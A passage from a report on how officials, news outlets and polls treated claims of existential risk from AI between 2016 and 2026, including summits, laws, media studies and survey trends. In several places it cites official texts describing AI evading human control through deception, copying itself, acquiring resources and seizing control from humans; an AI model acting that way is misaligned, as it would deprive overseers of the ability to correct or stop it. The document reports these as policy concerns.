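In Britain, a committee of 13 peers reached a similar conclusion in the House of Lords report *AI in the UK* (2018). They had discussed superintelligent machines, but wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that its real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They meant prejudice in automated decisions, data monopolies and lost jobs. They cited a written submission from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge, as evidence that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. The peers also wanted the government to convene a global summit on norms for AI. Britain hosted one five years later, but it was largely about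 the kind of danger they had set aside.

The British government's wording had changed by September 2021. Its *National AI Strategy*, published that month, says the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning AGI whose goals do not match people's. The subject takes up very little of the document, which has more than 60 pages and is mostly about growth, skills and light regulation. But the last of ten actions in the governance chapter is to work out how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The strategy came out 14 months before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to the chatbot or to the warnings of 2023.

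### The Senate, the European Commission and Bletchley

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare", and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was.

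Altman replied that he expected some jobs to disappear and better ones to replace them, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". The official record, the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows another witness, Gary Marcus, pointing out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and that it probably wasn't unemployment. Altman then said he feared that his industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

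Two weeks after testifying to senators, Sam Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk, which uses the word "extinction". As the head of an AI company, he apparently found it easier to endorse that word alongside hundreds of other people than to volunteer it to senators who were asking about jobs. At the hearing, senators from both parties worried about elections, fraud and children, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman proposed that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability.

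On 13 September, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament as a warning about "very real threats". She also proposed a global scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments. However, the only new programme she announced in that part of the speech would let AI start-ups train their models on Europe's public supercomputers.

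The strongest American measure of the period was the executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Its legal definition of a powerful model included one that might evade human control through deception.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A few days earlier he had quoted the extinction statement in a speech, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. The United States, China, India and the European Union were among those that signed the summit's declaration, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. The signatories agreed that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government listed two sources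 of danger in its press release, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the main areas of concern.

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction. A contributor to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, noticed this but gave the wording "maybe B+" and was more impressed by which countries had signed. The declaration's phrase "issues of control" can cover anything from a chatbot that ignores its instructions to a machine that nobody can stop. This breadth probably helped governments with different worries agree on the wording.

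Some officials at the summit resisted the emphasis on distant catastrophe. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, asked in London that week whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. She used the technical term "existential" in its ordinary sense to bring present harms into the discussion.

The Bletchley summit led to some lasting work. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and Yoshua Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. That is fairly close to the panel von der Leyen had asked for.

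### Whether earlier official papers left catastrophe out

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, treats von der Leyen's speech as evidence of a sudden change. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that official documents, such as a 2016 American document and a 2021 European Commission document, "never mention societal collapse" among AI's risks. He attributes the change to AI companies, which he thinks were trying to avoid regulation.

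Kayser-Bril's claim is wrong about the United States. The White House report of October 2016 mentions human extinction, which is worse than societal collapse, and the committee considered the danger and explained why it should not drive policy. He could still defend the narrow wording of his claim by replying that the committee was summarising other people's speculation and did not list extinction as a risk it accepted. The British strategy of 2021, which he does not mention, is a clearer counterexample because officials accepted the long-term risk themselves.

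His claim is better supported for the European Commission, whose April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Parliament had come closer to the topic he finds missing. In May 2016 a draft report for its legal affairs committee warned that AI could threaten humanity's ability to ensure "the survival of the species". The resolution that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept the idea that AI might eventually surpass human intellect but dropped the sentence about survival, evidently by choice.

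Kayser-Bril also reads the 2023 speech selectively. He writes that von der Leyen praised America's voluntary rules seconds after quoting the extinction warning, but in between she called for the Parliament and member states to adopt the AI Act, a binding law, as soon as possible. He adds that she pushed to water down the act a few months later, but the Commission proposed its main package of delays and simplifications in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

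In 2023, the claim that AI could cause catastrophe moved from the margins of official papers to the speeches of presidents and prime ministers. Officials had known about the claim for years but had not thought it should affect what they did.

### Paris and the American action plan

The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". In a speech there on 11 February, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also warned European governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

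About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the European Union, signed a final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain objected partly because it thought the text did not deal properly with national security, so its refusal does not show that it agreed with Vance.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed an order making it American policy to maintain the country's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials that year often spoke of growth, competition and security instead of catastrophe, and each of these concerns changed what they counted as a danger.

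Political leaders worried that their countries might miss out on the growth AI could bring. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI and said the race was far from over. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, advertised €109 billion of private investment in France.

Competition with China made caution seem risky, because slowing down might give a rival the lead. Vance made this argument to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. He said he had read the "AI 2027" scenario, but asked whether China would pause if America did. He feared that if it did not, Americans might be enslaved to Chinese AI. So the vice-president knew the argument about loss of control but thought losing to China was the more pressing danger, whereas his Paris speech alone would suggest that he had dismissed the argument.

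American officials had used this language before 2025. Trump's first White House promised "competitive military advantages" on an AI page. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, titled half of its draft report "Winning the Technology Competition" (NSCAI 2021). But these earlier officials mostly talked about competition alongside safety, while Vance used it as a reason to talk less about safety.

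In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to focus on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. But the institute continued its earlier work on loss of control over AI, and in July it launched a fund for research on keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

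The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. *Winning the Race* does not discuss human extinction, but it predicts that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", which is close to describing AI as an existential promise.

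The plan also keeps some safety work. It recommends testing whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, because officials cannot rely on a system in defence if they don't know how it will behave. The reversal was therefore only partial. Much of the research that people worried about extinction had asked for remained, but the stated reason for it was now national security.

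### China and the European Union

Other governments were describing AI differently from the United States in 2025. Chinese officials had long combined ambition with talk of control. In July 2017, the month of Musk's speech to the governors, the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and also called for AI to be safe and controllable. In September 2021, a government expert committee issued ethical norms saying that AI should always remain under human control. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated that phrase in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

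The most explicit Chinese text is a national standards committee's AI safety framework from September 2024. Its list of future risks includes AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. Few Western governments have described a takeover so directly in an official document.

This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. "Controllable" is a stock word in Chinese technology policy, where it often means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. The framework is also non-binding guidance, whereas China's binding rules for chatbots, in force since August 2023, mainly govern content, which must reflect "core socialist values". Still, the framework shows that the claim was acceptable in official Chinese writing. In July 2025, three days after the American action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

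The European Union did the most to turn Bletchley's language into law. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble repeats the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control". The 2021 proposal contained no such duties, and legislators added them while the wider debate was changing.

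On 10 July 2025, in the same month as the American plan for winning a race, the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with the act. It names loss of control over models as one of four systemic risks that companies have to examine. Later that year the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, which shows that Europe was also under pressure to loosen its rules.

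### The return of danger in 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks* includes a passage from the same debate in which a speaker urges the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent its development in Britain. The speaker also recommends the film *Ex Machina* to anyone who thinks people could simply unplug such a system.

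The 2026 speeches sound very different from the 2018 Lords report, but they gave only the views of peers who chose to speak in a short debate, while the report gave the view of a whole committee after months of evidence. MI5's warning is a better sign of change because it came from an official whose job is to assess threats.

American politicians moved further after OpenAI's disclosure in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Lichtenberg reports that a British Labour MP also proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Some of the year's hostility to AI concerned issues other than extinction. Lichtenberg adds that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved that summer to pause or restrict data centres, which many people feared would raise their electricity bills.

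On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government, which had earlier mocked concern about safety as hand-wringing, was now asking companies to hire auditors, though it still did not legally require them to.

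The accord's title makes the change look bigger than it is. According to *What's In A Name?*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The term, which officials used in 2016 for a remote and extreme possibility, can now refer to software that sorts tax forms, so its frequency in American documents no longer reveals much about how worried officials are.

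The bills before Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the licence Altman suggested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

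Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill's definition would criminalise AI that already exists. That is a serious problem for the bill, since it is hard to write a list of warning signs that catches dangerous systems in advance without also catching useful ones. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

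Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and the Chinese account again used the phrase "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had put in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

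Most of these texts oblige nobody to do anything:

| Measure | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Binding, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | Binding, with duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the act |
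| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Guides federal agencies and places no direct duties on AI companies |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| The three regulatory proposals and the superintelligence ban | 2026 | None unless Congress passes them |
| Understandings between Trump and Xi | November 2026 | None |

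## Studies of news coverage

Most people learned about the open letters, resignations and summits from the news. Several research teams have measured how newspapers and news websites covered AI. They agree that coverage grew enormously in the long run but disagree about whether it was mostly hopeful or worried. Few counted claims about extinction separately.

### How researchers count

These studies use *content analysis*, which means systematically coding and counting what texts say. Researchers choose outlets and dates, search for words such as "artificial intelligence" and remove false matches. They then draw up categories, such as loss of control or lost jobs, and people or software decide which ones fit each text.

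Small choices of method affect the results of these studies. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They chose paragraphs because people overlook relevant passages in a whole article, while a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

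Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if at least one worker ticked that concern. They checked the workers' answers themselves for one concern, AI's military uses. With one tick, about a fifth of the paragraphs they counted did not express the concern. Requiring two ticks eliminated these errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. They chose one tick because many of the concerns were rare, so their counts of rare concerns are probably a little too high.

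A rise in alarming articles can also mean several different things. Here is an invented example of a newspaper that publishes 10,000 articles a year:

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 100 | 600 |
| AI articles that mention extinction | 5 | 24 |
| Share of AI articles that mention extinction | 5% | 4% |
| Share of all articles that mention extinction from AI | 0.05% | 0.24% |
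| Share of AI articles with a negative tone | 20% | 30% |

The number of articles about extinction has almost quintupled, so someone who reads the whole newspaper will see far more of them. But their share of AI coverage has fallen, because that coverage grew even faster. The tone of AI coverage has become more negative for some other reason, perhaps a run of stories about students cheating. A study that reported only one of these measures could make the newspaper look either more or less alarmist.

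### Before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz found that the share of New York Times articles mentioning AI rose sharply from 2009. Over the thirty years they studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the study's last years.

This study did measure existential danger, or something close to it. Its category for loss of control covered scenarios like the one in the film *Ex Machina*, and another covered machines replacing or killing people. The list of hopes included immortality, so this is also one of the few studies to measure existential promise.

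The evidence for the trend is thin. Fast and Horvitz had only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year, and if the error rate for military uses applied here, about 44 of those were mistakes. But they found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, using a program trained on the workers' answers, so the trend was probably not peculiar to one newspaper.

Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues studied coverage of AI from 2009 to 2018 in five American newspapers, including USA Today and the Washington Post. According to the summary in Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, most coverage was about business and technology. Articles discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks, but they were more specific about the risks.

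Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman reached a gloomier conclusion, that the tone of coverage became gradually more critical during the 2010s. They studied 3,098 articles that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published over 11 years, using software to group the articles by vocabulary and count positive and negative words. They also found that a few reporters wrote a large part of the coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund note in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) that Cade Metz, who described the 2014 dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so one journalist's interests could noticeably affect the results.

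The published summaries of Chuan's study and of Nguyen and Hekman's describe risk in general and give no separate figure for existential danger. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports that another study by Nguyen found that 47% of articles focused on AI explicitly discussed risks. His four categories of risk were cybercrime and cyberwar, misinformation, surveillance and biased data, so the 47% could include no articles about extinction.

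### Before and after November 2022

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. They used software to label the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. For example, a sentence in which artists warn people against AI-generated images gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speaker.

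The biggest change was in the number of articles, which rose more than sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the true increase could be smaller.

The share of articles using the language of danger rose much less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. By these figures, there were about 300 such articles in the first six months and 2,260 in the second. If the share had stayed the same, the second period would still have had about 1,900. Most of the increase therefore came from the overall growth in AI news on these sites, and only a small part came from the rise in the share of articles using such language.

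The labels for danger included crime, theft and weapons, so an article about AI catching thieves could count as being about danger. To check this, two people read 200 of the danger sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. This shift was much larger than the one in the share of articles, which suggests that journalists had started to use the same vocabulary differently. The increase came mainly from specific abuses such as fraud, but vague threats also roughly doubled, to almost 30% of the danger sentences.

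"Warn" and related words became about three times as common relative to other language about AI. Mentions of political and business leaders also increased, as did quotations. Part of the growth in alarming language may therefore have come from journalists reporting warnings by a growing number of prominent people. The second six months included the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

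Ryazanov and colleagues did not code existential danger separately. Their nearest measure is the number of articles mentioning AGI, which rose from 15 to 100 but stayed at about 1.9% of the total. Mentions of AGI are only a rough guide to talk of extinction, because an article can discuss either subject without the other. The study period also ended on 31 May 2023, within days of the one-sentence statement on extinction, so it excludes most of the coverage that followed.

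Xian and colleagues describe much more positive coverage. They used software to classify the tone of 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. It rated 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative. Articles about regulation and security, 16% of the total, were less positive than those on the other large topics. But that category ranges from phishing emails to European law, and the study has no category for existential danger.

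### Why the studies disagree about tone

The choice of outlets explains part of the disagreement. Xian and colleagues found that local and specialised American outlets were more positive than national ones. They counted PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, in the local and specialised group. These two services supplied 3,076 of the articles studied, about three times as many as all the national American newspapers together. One Business Wire headline included the phrase "Critical Layer of Buyer Engagement Insights", while The Wall Street Journal, in the same collection, asked "How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?"

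The older studies relied heavily on the New York Times, but Ryazanov and colleagues excluded it because it requires a subscription. Comparing older and newer results therefore partly means comparing a serious newspaper with free websites.

The results also depend on the period studied and on whether a study measures how positive coverage is or how its tone changes. Fast and Horvitz found that most articles were optimistic, and Nguyen and Hekman found that the tone worsened. These findings are compatible because coverage can become more critical every year and still be mostly positive. Garvey and Maskal found no negative bias in New York Times coverage of AI from 1956 to 2018, but an average over six decades could easily hide a change in the last few years.

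Different methods can classify the same article differently. Xian and colleagues used a program trained to judge the emotional tone of tweets, and even on tweets it was right only about 74% of the time. It might well rate a calm report of a scientist's warning as neutral. Ryazanov and colleagues would count the same report as containing the language of danger because it includes the word "warning". Neither result would be wrong, but a newspaper full of such reports would look balanced in one study and alarmist in the other.

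News is also often negative whatever the subject. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that only mentioned AI in passing or matched the search by accident, such as stories about Air India.

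An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But North American coverage of other subjects was even more negative, with an estimated 40.8% of the comparison articles rated negative.

Piper and Pearman also asked language models what lesson each story conveyed. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to convey a cautionary lesson than articles from the other regions, but the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers controlled for tone. They counted lessons about risk, ethics, regulation and harm in general as cautionary, and did not measure existential danger.

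### Counts of existential danger

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the 16,312 articles that reported harms or risks and to sort these into categories. Existential risks, which included human extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6%, and threats to legal rights, such as discrimination, in 32.9%.

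The 7.24% is a share of the articles about harm and amounts to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of everything the researchers collected about AI. The true figure may be lower. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand. The model identified 95% of the harms they considered existential, but they classified a quarter of those it labelled existential as something else. If the same error rates held throughout, the 7.24% would fall to about 5.7%.

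The instructions to the model also appear to contain a copying error. They define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which closely resembles the definition of ethical problems. The model's high success rate on the researchers' own sample suggests that it relied on the category's name rather than the definition, or that the error is only in the printed version.

Allaham and colleagues give a single figure for the prominence of existential risk over almost three years, so they cannot show whether it increased. They did find a difference by political leaning, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles about harm.

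*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found political differences. Right-leaning outlets emphasised malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones emphasised its social, economic and environmental effects. It combined social, economic and environmental risks into a single category, which was among the most prominent overall. Allaham and colleagues counted environmental risks separately and found them in only 1.86% of articles about harm. A risk's ranking can thus depend on which other risks researchers group with it.

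Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Eleven were mainly about long-term risk, which included existential danger and other hypothetical scenarios, 31 were about short-term risk, and 32 were not about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but warnings about short-term risks increased more. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces about it, and in a sample this small, one writer can create the appearance of a national trend.

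In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find groups of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They named the groups afterwards instead of choosing categories in advance. The words closest to the centre of one Twitter group, which they called "Existential Risk", were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". The presence of "utopia" suggests that people wrote about AI's greatest promise and its greatest danger in much the same terms.

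The researchers used the name "X-risk Campaigns" for a group of newspaper terms that included both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", so the group probably mixes fear of extinction with campaigns against killer robots. The study therefore identifies existential danger as a theme in public discussion, but it does not show how many articles claimed AI could kill everyone. The same words also appear in articles that ridicule the idea.

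No known study counts extinction claims in the news for the whole of 2017 to 2025. The existing studies can't be combined into one series because they use different outlets and definitions, and some count paragraphs while others count articles. A proper count would follow the same outlets throughout, report both the number and the share of articles, and distinguish articles that endorse the claim from those that only quote or mock it. The best supported conclusion for now is that talk of existential danger remained a small part of AI coverage but reached many more people because AI coverage grew so much.

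Evidence about existential promise is even weaker. Most of these studies record whether an article was positive, but a positive article may be about customer-service software rather than the end of disease or scarcity.

None of these studies measures how coverage affected readers, which experiments could test. Some people may stop listening. Anthis and colleagues also interviewed AI professionals, including a software engineer who said in 2023 that when he heard words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

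## Opinion polls

Polls can show whether the public believed the warnings about AI, which article counts can't, but pollsters have mostly asked a new question each time. Comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare, according to Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics. The best evidence comes from two pollsters who have asked Americans about AI and the end of the human race in the same words more than once.

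### The repeated questions

Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that 44% of 1,005 American adults surveyed by telephone were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". When Monmouth repeated the question at the end of January 2023, 55% were worried.

The British polling company YouGov polls online and words the question differently, asking how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". It asked more than 20,000 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and a much smaller sample that November (YouGov, 2023), and has repeated the question several times since.

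| Pollster | Date | People surveyed | Very worried or concerned | Very or somewhat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | March–April 2015 | 1,005 | 16% | 44% |
| Monmouth | January 2023 | 805 | 25% | 55% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| YouGov | November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| YouGov | March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 39% |
| YouGov | November–December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | about 1,100 (assumed) | – | 37% |
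| YouGov | June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

Monmouth and YouGov ran separate series with different questions. Monmouth asked about AI threatening the human race and YouGov about AI ending it, so the lower figure in YouGov's poll a couple of months later, 46% against Monmouth's 55%, doesn't mean that worry fell. YouGov also lets people answer "not sure", and 13% did in April 2023. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned, which is close to Monmouth's figure.

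Monmouth's 11-point rise between 2015 and 2023 is too large to be a sampling accident. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Monmouth gives margins of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023, which combine to 6.5. The 2015 margin seems to leave out the effect of weighting, the adjustment that makes a sample resemble the population. If weighting widened it by the same proportion as the 2023 margin, the combined margin would be 7.7, still below 11.

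Monmouth conducted its second poll two months after ChatGPT's release and two months before the pause letter, so most Americans were already worried before the open letters of 2023 and before Geoffrey Hinton left Google. ChatGPT may have contributed to the worry, since 60% had heard of it or similar products. But with only two polls in eight years, nobody can tell whether worry jumped that winter or had been rising since 2015.

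Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. The share who thought AI would do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share who thought thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. When another pollster asked the question about harm in 1987, 39% expected more harm than good. Americans were about as pessimistic about AI in general as they had been for a generation, but more of them now worried about human extinction.

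The two pollsters disagree about which age group worries more. In January 2023, Monmouth found more worry among people aged 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%). In April, YouGov found the reverse, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned and only 30% of those aged 65 and over. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in ten weeks, so the telephone poll and the online panel probably reached different kinds of young and old people. By the spring of 2026, YouGov's age gap had vanished, with 43% of the youngest group concerned and 44% of the oldest. Claims that either the young or the old are more worried are therefore doubtful.

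### Why concern fell after 2023

YouGov's figure fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The margin of error for comparing the two polls is about four points, so the fall was real, at least among the sort of people who answer YouGov's surveys.

The April 2023 figure was little affected by the preceding question, which quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". People complained about this lead-in, and within days YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens to check its effect. The second poll left the question about the pause until later. It first asked how likely people thought it was that AI would end humanity, and it put the question about concern only to those who didn't call this impossible. It also asked about eight other threats. Again, 46% were concerned. However, both polls took place within three weeks of the pause letter,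 when AI was receiving heavy news coverage.

Part of the later decline in concern came from people becoming unsure rather than reassured. The "not sure" group grew from 11% in November 2023 to about 17% in March 2024, when YouGov found 39% concerned. Excluding those who were unsure, the concerned share was 53% in April 2023, 48% in November and 47% the following March, so most of that decline had happened by November.

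The public became slightly less concerned between April and November 2023, which suggests that it did not simply follow the experts. During those months, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio went public with their fears about AI, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the statement on extinction, and the British government held a summit about catastrophic AI risks.

One plausible explanation is that people were thinking about AI less. Answers to a question about concern depend partly on how much someone has been thinking about the subject, and in early April 2023 many people had just heard about GPT-4 and the pause letter. As the novelty wore off, even people who still thought the danger was real would have thought of it less readily.

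Familiarity is a less convincing explanation. YouGov reported that the share of people who ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% at the end of that year, and some may have become less worried after seeing chatbots make silly mistakes. But in April 2023, 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. At the end of 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were again more concerned than average. Using AI could still calm people if those who are already worried are more inclined to try it. To find out, a pollster would have to follow the same individuals over time, but these polls draw a new sample each time.

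### Whether the rise of 2025 was real

In YouGov (2025), the share concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% in June. With samples of about 1,100, six points could be noise. The check goes as follows, assuming that the March sample was about as large as the June one:

1. The standard error of a percentage, which is its typical random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. For March this is √(0.37 × 0.63/1,100), or 1.46 points. For June it is √(0.43 × 0.57/1,112), or 1.48 points.
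2. The standard error of the difference is √(1.46² + 1.48²), or 2.08 points.
3. Weighting makes a sample less precise. YouGov's survey of spring 2026 had a published margin of 3.8 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have had one of 2.96, so weighting widened it by a factor of 1.29. Applying the same factor here gives about 2.7 points.
4. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or just over five points.

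The six-point rise passes the test, but only narrowly. Each figure is rounded to a whole number, so the unrounded difference could be as small as five points, which would fail. YouGov also asked dozens of questions about AI in these surveys, and with that many, a few will pass by chance.

The neighbouring polls are much stronger evidence of a rise. Concern averaged 36.5% in the two polls before it, at the end of 2024 and in March 2025, and 44% in the two after it, in June 2025 and the spring of 2026. Combining the polls in pairs cuts the margin of error for the difference to about 3.8 points, and the gap of 7.5 points is about twice that. Concern did recover, and by the spring of 2026 it was roughly back to its level of April 2023. Among people with an opinion it stood at 54%, compared with 53% three years earlier.

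YouGov's respondents are people who signed up to take surveys, and they may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting can't fix. If they differ in the same way every time, the error mostly cancels out when one poll is compared with another, so changes between polls are more reliable than the percentages in any single poll.

The recovery, unlike the rise in Monmouth's polls, coincided with a general worsening of opinion about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Workers' fear for jobs in their own industry doesn't seem to have driven this. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of those jobs fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

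### Pew's series and other countries

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in August 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 52% in June 2026.

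McClain and Park (2026) write in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that Americans have become increasingly worried over the years. That is true when measured from 2021, but all of the increase in the national figure happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Concern among young adults has kept rising, as has the expectation that AI will reduce the number of jobs. In June 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

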